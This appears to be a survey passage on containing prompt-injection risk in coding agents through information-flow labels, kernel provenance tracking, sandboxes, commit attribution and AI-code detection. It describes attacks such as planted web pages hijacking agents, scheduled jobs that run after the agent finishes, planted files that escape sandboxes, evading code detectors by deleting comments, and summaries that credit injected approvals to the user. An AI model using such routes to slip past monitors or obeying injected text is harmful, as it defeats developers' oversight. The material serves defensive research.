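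Untrusted labels spread faster because labels on files have to be fairly crude. In Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues built, a command that opens a file counts as having read all of it. Everything a command writes gets the labels of everything it read, even files it read after writing. A folder has one label for all the names in it, so if the setup script creates one file in the project's main folder, any command that later lists that folder is tainted. Editing an untrusted file from a clean conversation leaves it untrusted, because Flowsh joins the new label with the old one. Only software outside the sandbox, such as the developer's own tools, can reset the label.

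### Label spread in simulated tasks

Splitting a job among several agents can slow the spread of untrusted labels, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps, using a simulator that contains no language model. Each simulated task is a random graph of tool calls, with an arrow from each call to any call that needs its output. The simulator divides the calls among agents, marks some as sources of a restrictive label, and runs each call after those whose output it needs. An agent that receives labelled information keeps the label for the rest of the task. The labels in the simulation mark sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data would spread in the same way.

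The researchers used the spread of labels as a stand-in for lost usefulness:

loss = calls that introduce the restrictive label or run under it ÷ all calls

excess loss = loss with the chosen layout of agents − loss with an ideal layout

In the ideal layout, any two agents that need to exchange results have a direct link, and there are no other links. The date-library task has only one agent, so its layout doesn't matter. The web page introduces the label at step 3, and steps 4 and 5 run under it, so the loss is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

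With five agents, 20 tool calls and four calls that introduced the label, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which a central agent relays every message, and about 3 points for a ring. Relaying causes this loss because an agent that passes on labelled information picks up the label itself. Across the nine fixed layouts tested, loss fell almost consistently as the share of possible direct links rose (a rank correlation of −0.96). A coding agent that hands out work to helpers and collects their results forms a star with them, so this common design contains labels poorly.

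Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did assigning the calls that introduce labels to a few dedicated agents. But more agents also means more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of connections from 10 to 190.

These results describe how labels spread in random simulated tasks, not how well real agents perform. A call that runs under a restrictive label may still be allowed, and real software tasks may have quite different graphs from random ones. The more robust finding is that even the ideal layout had substantial losses, because some calls need the labelled information. For example, if the setup script follows the web page's instructions, it depends on that page however the agents are arranged.

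Something therefore has to remove labels, or keep them out of the main context in the first place. Each way of doing so adds something that the system has to trust:

| Remedy | How it works | What the system newly has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The model writes its output again from trusted inputs only | That the harness really left out the untrusted inputs |
| Predicted influence | The harness drops the labels of inputs that the output doesn't seem to have used | A statistical prediction about the model |
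| Temporary branch | A disposable copy of the conversation reads the untrusted text | The rules for what may come back |
| Endorsement | A person declares the data trusted | That person's judgement |

### Dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that giving a model's response the labels of its entire context may be overly conservative. Often the model didn't need the untrusted part. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test for this and then make sure of it. With only two labels, the procedure is:

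1. The model writes an output *y* using everything in its context.
2. The harness measures how well the model would have predicted *y* from the trusted inputs alone.
3. If the prediction is worse by no more than a set tolerance λ, the model writes a new output from the trusted inputs alone.
4. The harness discards *y* and uses the new output, which it labels trusted.

In the date-library task, the model could probably have corrected the test's expected value without reading the web page, so that edit could become trusted. The setup script would stay untrusted, because the model would be unlikely to have written the page's installation steps without seeing them. The second `pytest` run would still need the strict tier, since it loads the package the script installed.

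If the harness misjudges influence in step 2, the output gets worse, but untrusted text still can't get through because the new output never depended on it. Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. When they supplied the relevant articles, a small Llama 2 model improved the label in 57% of the cases where improvement was possible. But in 23% of its upgrades, it had dropped an article that the correct answer needed. Current models might do better, but the tests used separate documents and short conversations. A coding agent's context is a long chain in which each message builds on earlier ones, so removing one web page can mean removing most of what came after it.

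Regeneration also requires running the model again. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the original output and predicting which inputs it used. It reads the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. These weights alone don't reliably show which inputs were used, because a model can attend heavily to text that it doesn't use, and the researchers proved that text can decide an output despite receiving almost no attention. Sightline therefore trains a classifier on examples in which other language models judged whether each input reached the output.

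To limit the errors, Sightline sets its threshold from known cases. Suppose it has examples from 1,000 software projects and may miss at most 1% of the inputs that really did influence an output. It draws one such input from each project and sorts them by the classifier's score. The threshold is the score in position *k* from the bottom, where

*k* = ⌊0.01 × (1,000 + 1)⌋ = 10

Sightline drops the label of any input that scores below the tenth-lowest example. If new projects resemble the old ones statistically, the chance of missing a true influence is at most 10 in 1,001.

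On four open models and more than 2,000 unseen projects, Sightline missed about 1% of true influences and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, taking 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. But only 12–14% of the inputs in those programs did not reach the output, so it removed roughly 5–9% of all labels. Agents may benefit more because their contexts contain a lot of old material. On 120 tool-call steps from AgentDojo, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9%, within the 5% limit set for that test. A policy that blocked untrusted actions stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

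Errors are more serious with Sightline than with regeneration. When Sightline misses an influence, an output shaped by untrusted text counts as trusted, and the harness could run it in the loose tier. Even at a 1% miss rate, Sightline would miss about one of the 100 true influences in a long task, on average. The guarantee also depends on new inputs resembling the calibration examples, and an attacker has every reason to write text that doesn't. AgentDojo is older than Sightline, so nobody designed its attacks to evade the classifier. A harness could combine the strengths of both methods by using Sightline to choose which inputs to leave out and then regenerating the output without them, though this requires a second model call.

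### Reading in a temporary branch

*APPA* leaves the strict rules for combining labels alone and gives the agent ways to continue after a refusal. Once a context is untrusted, no amount of further reading can make it trusted again, so a harness that only blocks calls will leave the agent stuck. APPA's monitor instead reports which of four remedies would help:

- The agent can complete a required earlier step.
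- An approved authority, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, can permit that exact call once.
- A registered program can produce a cleaned version of the data or supply a missing label.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a temporary branch.

For the date library, the agent would create a branch just before step 3, starting with a copy of the conversation and its label. Before the branch reads the web page, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, such as "upgrade needed: yes or no" and a version number from a short list, with no free text allowed. Only the branch becomes untrusted when it reads the page. The harness passes back the answer and discards the branch, and the main agent writes its own upgrade command in a context that is still trusted.

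As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, an attacker can still make the branch return a false answer from the permitted list. Whoever deploys the system must be willing to accept a wrong version number from this list. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo what it did to the computer. If the branch ran the page's setup script, the package would still be on the disk, and the next `pytest` run could load it.

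The researchers tested APPA on 20 corporate scenarios they wrote themselves, such as sending legal documents after the right people had approved them. Across three models, it completed 88–90% of the runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. The same system with permissive rules completed about as many, but attacks succeeded in at least 30% of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies, so most of the benefit came from helping the agent recover. The scenarios involved prerequisites and approvals, which suit APPA's remedies unusually well, and none involved repairing software.

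APPA treats the model as untrusted, so a hijacked model can't grant itself permission. But the monitor, each tool's description of what it reads and changes, the cleaning programs and the authorities all have to be correct. A team whose agent may run any command-line program would have a lot to configure.

### Endorsing data instead of approving actions

When the task requires following the web page's instructions, only someone with authority over the task can decide whether to trust the page for that purpose. Deliberately choosing to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement as limited to a defined purpose, so a developer might endorse the page as a guide to installing one package without trusting it for anything else.

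Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user for endorsement when it needs to open a variable containing untrusted text. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, each of which requires an action that the policy allows only in a trusted context. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs without asking again. When the agent only needs to summarise the email, it can skip the endorsement because no restricted action will follow.

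The researchers use two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person during task *i*, and let *n* be the number of tasks.

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of *v*ᵢ over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- **TCR@*k***, the task completion rate within *k* interventions, is the number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*, divided by *n*.

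The email task adds 10 to the load if the user approves each action, and it counts as complete only when *k* is at least 10. With endorsement it adds 1, and it counts from *k* = 1. On AgentDojo, the results with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Completed, any number of interventions | Completed with at most one | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 63.2% | 52.0 |
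| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 66.2% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 72.7% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 79.5% | 7.3 |

Prudentia asked for help far less often and completed slightly more tasks, but this advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it had a higher load than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). The load can also mislead because it excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails every difficult task will seem to need little supervision.

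Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. Across four models, attacks at least partly hijacked the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, and it needed between one and nearly four approvals per task. No attack hijacked Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading what anyone has written. WASP therefore shows the value of keeping unneeded text hidden but hardly tests endorsement.

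Endorsement removes a check from every action that follows. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the email, the agent will do it without asking, but a user approving the jobs one by one could notice it. The AgentDojo results are based on the assumption that people stop any harmful action they are asked about. For the date library, the developer would have to read the whole web page, including any hidden text, and judge whether the package was genuine.

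The harness can at least stop an attacker from granting the endorsement. In Garby and colleagues' language LLMbda, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates this with a small example. LLMbda's endorsement also can't make secret data public. Prudentia has no general way to do that either, because whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the user approves each such action separately.

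### How carefully people answer

Any remedy that asks the user to decide depends on how carefully the user answers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. An example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` that doesn't show what the script does.

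Asking fewer questions should help people answer carefully, provided the system still asks about the actions that attacks use. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. The size of the effect depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. The paper also warns against skipping a prompt based on the agent's own report of where a call came from.

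Flowsh asks the user fewer and more informative questions. On the office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the lax sandbox, though its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. It asks about file changes only after the command has run, so the user sees which protected files the command would alter. The developer would see that the setup script had tried to change files outside the project, which is much more useful than seeing the script's name. The developer still couldn't tell from the prompt whether the new package was malicious.

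## Can origin be followed into files and running processes?

A harness can label only what passes through it. When the agent runs `python3 setup.py`, the harness sends one command and gets back one block of text. In between, the script might start an installer that downloads a package, writes hundreds of files and starts other programs. None of these actions is a tool call, so a check on tool calls misses them.

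Files can also let an attack continue after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hijacked agent that adds an entry to the computer's list of hourly jobs and then finishes. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the attacker's script. The agent didn't start the scheduler, so the agent's log doesn't record the run.

Code has to go through the kernel to start a program or open a file, whatever route it takes. Several research systems therefore track origin in the kernel, using a Linux feature called eBPF.

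eBPF lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Each program runs when a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file, and can keep notes in tables that it consults later. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't misuse memory. According to *eBPF Documentation*, loading one normally requires administrator rights, so an ordinary agent process can't install programs of its own.

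An agent with administrator rights could probably disable the monitor, and the systems below generally assume that the agent can't tamper with the kernel. But removing those rights caused most of the drop in success in Davidovich and colleagues' tests. A team that lets the agent keep administrator rights inside a microVM, as Docker does, can't rely on a monitor in that microVM's kernel.

### Matching prompts to system events

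AgentSight, an early system (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), records the agent's conversation and the kernel's events separately, then matches them. It links an event to a model's reply using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the event involves a file or address that appears in the reply. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious activity.

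In one test, a planted web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The monitoring slowed three ordinary tasks by an average of 2.9%. But AgentSight would miss the hourly job, because the scheduler's process doesn't descend from the agent's and an hour is far longer than the matching window.

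### Agent-Warden's four rules

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the record to the processes and files themselves so that it survives such delays. Each process or file has a mark *m*, which is 1 if the agent may have affected it and 0 otherwise. The agent's own process starts at 1, and four kinds of event pass the mark on. In the table, ∨ means "or", so the result is 1 if either side is 1.

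| Event | New mark | In the date-library task |
|---|---|---|
| Process *p* starts child *c* | *m*(*c*) = *m*(*p*) | The agent starts the setup script, which gets the mark |
| Process *p* writes file *f* | *m*(*f*) = *m*(*f*) ∨ *m*(*p*) | The script installs the package, and its files get the mark |
| Process *p* reads file *f* | *m*(*p*) = *m*(*p*) ∨ *m*(*f*) | The next day, the developer runs `pytest`, which reads the package and gets the mark |
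| Child *c* exits | *m*(parent) = *m*(parent) ∨ *m*(*c*) | `pytest` finishes, and the developer's terminal session gets the mark |

Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark, because the kernel attaches the mark to the file itself and not to its name.

The exit rule marks too many processes and files. The terminal session may have received only a pass or fail result from `pytest`, but everything the developer later starts from that session inherits the mark. If that includes a code editor, every file the editor saves is marked too. Cui and colleagues accept these false positives so that an agent can't hide its involvement by giving work to a helper process that exits quickly. They also note that Linux sometimes gives an orphaned process a new parent, such as systemd, the program that manages background services. The mark could then spread to services unrelated to the agent.

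Dropping the exit rule would not fully solve the problem. *HADES* (2024) describes "dependency explosion", in which a monitor treats everything a long-running process has read as a cause of everything it later writes. If an editor stays open all day and reads one marked file, everything it writes afterward would be marked too. A survey, *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), concludes that algorithms can only reduce the problem and that a real solution requires more detailed records, which take substantial resources to collect.

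Agent-Warden's mark also differs from an authorship label, because when the agent runs `pytest` at step 1, the process gets the mark even though the team wrote all the code. A harness choosing a tier would do better to ignore the process's mark and check the marks on the files the process is about to load, because they show which files the model changed. Before step 5, the test file that the model corrected would have a mark and the team's untouched modules would not.

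The marks may be missing when the harness checks for them, though. Agent-Warden keeps them in memory, so a restart erases them, and the kernel may also discard them when memory runs short. Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, avoids this by storing each label on disk with its file, so later sessions can find it. Agent-Warden also misses some ways of passing data, including pipes between programs and files that a program maps directly into memory.

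These gaps would matter more if Agent-Warden blocked anything, but it only records. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) warns that a system using provenance to prevent actions needs complete and accurate records, because a missing event can hide a flow and a false one can implicate a harmless process.

Cui and colleagues tested it on a scenario in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program later read. It found every expected link in all 120 runs, across two machines and two ways of storing the marks. The researchers designed the scenario around those links, so the test shows that the rules work as intended but not how often they would mark ordinary work unnecessarily. The monitoring added 0.2–1.1% to running time on a fast desktop processor and 3.5% on a slower ARM one.

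### Enforcing rules in the kernel

ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built, uses labels to stop actions as well as record them. An operator or agent writes each rule in a small language that the system translates into checks inside the kernel. A rule specifies where a label comes from, which operation to watch for and what to do about it. Suppose a rule forbids data from `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, from reaching the network:

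1. A script reads `.env`, and the kernel gives the script's process a label.
2. The script copies the contents to a temporary file, which gets the same label.
3. Another program reads the copy and gets the label too.
4. When that program tries to connect to an outside address, the kernel finds the label and refuses.
5. The harness tells the model which rule it broke and why.

Rules can also depend on the order of events. To enforce "run the tests before committing", the kernel records whether the test command has succeeded since the last change to the source code. A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards or send the model a reminder.

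Labels in ActPlane normally only accumulate, so they can creep here as they do in a conversation. The researchers suggest clearing them by starting a fresh process, although an agent can't clear labels that belong to the operator's rules, which load before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its helpers but can't weaken the ones it inherits.

ActPlane lets agents write rules, a choice based on the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of 2,116 statements in these files, 1,361 were instructions to do or avoid something. ActPlane could enforce 607 of these (45%), and most of the others concerned the contents of files or things like tone. Most instructions also left out details a computer would need. Among those that a system could check at all, 74% depended on the project or the task, for example on which command "the full test suite" refers to. The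 agent has usually read enough of the project to work out such details.

The researchers' example instructions restrict actions, such as pushing directly to the main branch, regardless of who wrote the code. This is weak evidence about what developers want, since few would think to write rules about origin for tools that can't track it.

To compare ActPlane with checks on tool calls, the researchers chose 38 of the rules and had an agent generate five sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule. The other three broke it directly in a tool call, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. The alternatives included FIDES, which applies information-flow control to tool calls. A defence succeeded on a violation only if the agent then complied with the rule.

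| Defence | Violations corrected | Obedient sessions left alone | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model checks each tool call | 44 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns check each tool call | 38 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 of 114 | 52 of 76 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 75 of 76 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 58 of 76 | 75.8% |

All the defences did about equally well on direct violations. When the violation was inside a harmless-looking file, the checks on tool calls caught almost nothing, and ActPlane had its largest advantage. Many of the rules tested have nothing to do with untrusted data, so these results don't show that FIDES is bad at what it was designed to do.

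Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent complied after fewer than a third of those. ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent had obeyed, nearly always because the model had written a rule too broadly. Letting the model revise its rules raised detection to 94.7%, but the researchers gave it evidence from the violations its rules had missed and then retested the rules on those same violations.

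Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe. It stopped 78 of the 106 cases in which an unprotected agent had caused harm, but also intervened in 16% of the tasks the unprotected agent had handled safely. A model wrote the rules from the task descriptions alone, so this protection didn't depend on knowing where any code came from.

With 32 rules, ActPlane made a replayed agent session take 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. A comparison with a similar system shows much larger slowdowns for programs that do little except open and read files.

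That system, *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the group behind Agent-Warden and replaces the rule language with three choices for each listed file: allow access, deny it, or allow it but cut off the network afterwards. A model can suggest the choices, but a person makes them before the task begins. If a script reads a customer list under the third setting, neither the script nor any program that reads its output can send data out.

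ContractWarden restricts the parent of a restricted process only if the parent reads something the child produced, such as text sent through a pipe. The child's exit alone doesn't restrict the parent. Agent-Warden doesn't follow pipes, which may be why it needs the cruder exit rule. Tracking more channels can therefore reduce false marks as well as missed ones.

In tests made up of file operations, ContractWarden added 12–13% to running time on a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one, while ActPlane added 33–61% and 137–179%. ContractWarden's developers ran the comparison, using an older fixed version of ActPlane. For a `pytest` run that loads many small files, the overhead would probably fall between these figures and the single-digit ones.

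### Files that run after leaving the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a process can do, but it may not limit what happens to the files the process leaves behind. A coding agent has to write to the project folder, and the developer's own tools run some of its contents. An editor may start tasks when someone opens the folder, and Git follows settings stored in the repository. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a published series of seven sandbox escapes. Most worked by planting a file that a tool outside the sandbox later ran, without breaking the sandbox itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the only attack that got past the standard sandbox also relied on such a file.

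Commey's defence, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. It handles each action as follows:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read the project, open network connections or start programs. It can only send requests to a separate program, the broker.
2. The broker works out which file, program or address a request really refers to, because an innocent-looking name can be a link to a protected file.
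3. The broker allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person, who sees the real target.
4. If the request starts a program, the broker runs it in another sandbox, which enforces the same rules on files and blocks both network access and the starting of further programs.

The rules cover files that developer tools are known to run. Where possible, they identify a file by the features those tools look for, so an attacker can't get around a rule just by renaming a folder. A direct request to write such a file usually needs approval, and a program's attempt to write one simply fails.

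Origin has almost no effect on these decisions. The exception is that an agent can read a sensitive file without approval if the agent wrote the file's current contents. The broker checks this by comparing the contents with a fingerprint it recorded when the agent wrote them. Loosening the rule based on origin is safe here because reading the file gives the agent no information it didn't already have.

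Commey tested the system on a Mac with 74 scripted attacks, 8 of which planted files for outside tools to run. The other tests were 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows of the kind developers carry out every day.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Planted-file attacks that succeeded | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 74 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
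| List of permitted tools | 66 of 74 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list and a command sandbox | 56 of 74 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Zero-Trust Agent Cells | 2 of 74 | 0 of 8 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address. The system blocked 58 of the others and held 14 for a person to review, including 5 of the planted-file attacks. If a tired reviewer approved those 14 without reading them, many would presumably succeed.

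The comparison probably favours the new system somewhat. Commey modelled the command sandbox on those in real products but did not test the products themselves. Commey also developed the attacks and the defence together, which exposed eight flaws in the defence. In one, an agent could get approval to read a harmless file and then use that approval to read a different file.

Three of the seven workflows failed, which is a serious loss. One failed because it created a Python virtual environment (a project's private set of packages), another because its build started other programs, and the third because it used a form of Git commit that the system forbids. Most large builds start other programs, so a large project would probably have more failures than these tests suggest. In the date-library task, `pytest` could probably run, but the setup script would fail when it tried to download the package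 or start an installer. Ordinary requests took about 4 milliseconds each, which is minor compared with the failures.

The list of dangerous files can never be complete, because someone has to update it for each new tool that runs files from a project. Tests and build scripts can't go on the list, because the agent has to edit them to do its job and the developer has to run them afterwards. Commey concludes that only a review of the change can protect against a malicious edit to one of these files.

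The corrected test file in the date library is such a file. If it carried a kernel mark, the developer's tools could run `pytest` in a strict tier until someone has reviewed the edit. But something outside the agent's sandbox would have to check for the mark before each run.

### From a process to a sentence

The kernel can't distinguish the helper script in step 2 from the setup script in step 4. The same agent process wrote both, and Agent-Warden gives both the same mark. The model read a web page between writing the two scripts, but the kernel has no record of what the model read.

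AgentLoupe gets closer by intercepting the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted. It labels each new prompt and passes that label to the processes and files that result. In two demonstrations, Bao and colleagues traced the hourly job to the request that created it, and a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had saved in a project file. To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe gives a new prompt its own label and keeps a link to the old label. It slowed three tasks by 4.5–8.0%, but the researchers haven't measured how often its labels are wrong or missing.

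All five steps of the date-library task come from one request, so AgentLoupe would probably give them the same label. Flowsh can give them different labels because the harness passes it the context's label before each command. But the setup script's label would show only that the model had read the web page, not which sentence on it, if any, influenced the script.

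## Where do records of who wrote what get lost?

A label on the setup script helps only as long as it stays with the script's content. The developer may commit the script to the project's repository, the harness may shorten the conversation that produced it, and the agent may save what it learned for a later session. Each step copies the content to a new place, often without recording its origin.

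### What a commit records

Git, the system most software projects use to store versions of their code, saves changes in units called commits. Each commit records an author's name and email address, but Git takes these from the committer's own settings, so they are weak evidence of who wrote the code. Git also stores almost nothing about a file besides its contents, so an integrity label kept elsewhere on the disk won't reach anyone who downloads the repository.

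Some coding agents add a line to the commit message naming the tool as a co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used these lines, along with account names, author names and email addresses, to find AI-written commits. That method misses any commit if someone removed these signs. Projects also disagree about whether they want such marks. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 open-source AI policies and found that 137 require contributors to disclose AI use, while 131 give no guidance on disclosure. The policy of requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to delete AI co-author lines and take ownership of all the code. Most developers in the data behind *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) mentioned AI tools in some way, but very few credited a tool with writing code.

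The Linux kernel project tried requiring a standard "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model, but gave it up within months. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. By October the project had decided to drop the requirement, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) describes a plan to put that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git doesn't normally store that email with the code.

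The Linux kernel did keep a different record, the "Signed-off-by" line. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a person to add this line and requires that person to review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The line may be the more useful of the two records for choosing an isolation tier, because reviewed and accepted code counts as operator-written, but it is only as reliable as the review.

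*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also record the model's name, a link to the conversation and a fingerprint of the lines. To find out who wrote a line, a tool uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the line's range in that commit's record.

The lookup can fail after ordinary Git operations. Rebasing a branch replays its commits on top of newer work and gives each one a new identifier, so a record filed under the old identifier no longer matches. The fingerprint still works if code moves unchanged, but it fails if a formatting tool alters a single space. Cursor leaves rebases, merges and storage to whoever implements the format. It also doesn't specify how to detect code that an agent's script wrote, though it suggests comparing the files before and after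 the script runs.

A complete record for the date library would mark the corrected test as AI-written. A reader would have to follow the link and read the conversation to see whether the web page had shaped the correction. A draft schema by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines a list of who produced which code with a record of the session that produced it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. For each commit, the open-source tool agentdiff signs a record of the agent's name, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable, but it can't supply missing information about an agent whose activity the tool didn't capture.

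Two widely used systems sign finished software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a provenance statement in which a build service records which version of the source code it built a file from. Sigstore lets a person or an automated job sign with an existing login instead of a long-lived key, and enters the signature in a public log. Together they make it much harder to replace a genuine package with a fake one.

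| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author | The name and address in someone's Git settings | Who made the commit |
| Signed commit | Something with access to a certain key signed this commit | Whether a person or a model wrote the code |
| AI co-author line | Someone, or some tool, declared AI help | Undeclared help, and which lines it affected |
| Agent Trace record | A tool attributed certain lines to a person, a model or both | Whether the tool was right, and what swayed the model |
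| SLSA provenance | A build service made this file from this source version | Who wrote the source, and why |
| Sigstore signature | A certain account signed this file, with an entry in a public log | Who wrote the file, and whether it is safe |

Suppose the web page in step 3 leads the agent to weaken a test, the developer commits the change, and the project's build service packages and signs the library. The signatures are all valid and the signed statements are all true, but they contain no record of the web page. The agent may also sign the commit itself, because Git can sign with SSH keys and Docker's microVMs let the agent use the developer's keys by default.

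A harness can still use signatures to confirm that a file matches the version the team approved. If the test file doesn't match, that is a good reason to use the strict tier, whoever made the change.

### Guessing authorship from the code

When the records are missing, a detector can try to infer authorship from the code's style. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built one by training two versions of a small language model, one on AI-written files and one on human-written files. Each token gets a score:

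score = log(probability under the AI version) − log(probability under the human version)

A positive score means the token looks more like AI-written code. Another model combines the scores within blocks of eight lines, and the file's score is the average over its blocks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human files in the test. They measured macro F1, which averages the accuracy scores for the two classes. A detector that labelled every file human would score between 33% and 40%.

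| How a model produced the code | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Wrote a file from a description | 86.3% |
| The same, with models the detector had not seen | 90.7% |
| Wrote its own version of a human file | 83.3% |
| Tidied a human file in place | 62.9% |
| Completed a human file | 60.8% |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 50.4% |

The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the test is reasonably current. The detector does well on whole files and poorly on the last three kinds, which are much closer to what a coding agent does in an existing project. Averaged over all six kinds, it detected 48.4% of the files that contained AI-written code. In a project where half the files contain some AI-written code, so would about a third of the files the detector labelled as human-written, and a harness that relied on those labels would run that code in the looser tier.

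Identifying which lines are AI-written is harder still. On code from before 2022, the detector wrongly flagged under 1% of files as AI-written, but 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of lines. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tested two existing detectors on human-written Python files in which models had replaced some parts, and the better one reached an F1 score of only 0.56 on individual lines. Xu and colleagues raised this to 0.625. But their detector gives a random AI-written line a higher score than a random human-written line only 59% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

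Accuracy also falls when the code differs from the training examples. In *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained mostly on short solutions to algorithm problems were tested on research code, general software and unfamiliar programming languages. All of them scored below random guessing. In a separate test, the best detector labelled 58% of the hybrid files as fully AI-written. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) found that simple prompting could disguise AI-written code from most detectors. Training on a few disguised examples largely solved the problem, but an attacker can keep looking for new disguises. When Xu and colleagues made a simpler version of their detector ignore comments, its detection rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so deleting the comments might be enough to evade detection.

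Even a perfect detector of AI-written code would not show how strictly to contain that code. It would label handwritten malware as human-written, and it would label the setup script as AI-written whether or not the web page was poisoned. If the harness recorded the model writing a file, there is no need to guess the file's origin from its style.

### How a summary can change who said something

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness has a model summarize it, discards most or all of the original, and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction, and Codex's shortened history is an example. The summary may become the agent's only record of who said what.

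Before compaction, the harness stores each message's role, such as user, assistant or tool, in a separate field. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares two ways of passing these messages to the summarizing model. Some harnesses keep the role in its own field. Others join the conversation into one long string and mark the speaker with a short text label before each message. These harnesses don't alter matching labels that appear inside a web page or file. If the page about the time-zone package contains a line formatted like one of the developer's messages, the summarizing model can't distinguish it from a real one.

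Dabirsiaghi planted text in tool output that falsely claimed standing approval to run a setup command. Dabirsiaghi then ran each harness's own summarizing instructions on three current models, with 15 trials per harness.

| How the harness passes messages | Harness | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened text | Pi, OpenCode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| Flattened text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
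| Flattened text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate role field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

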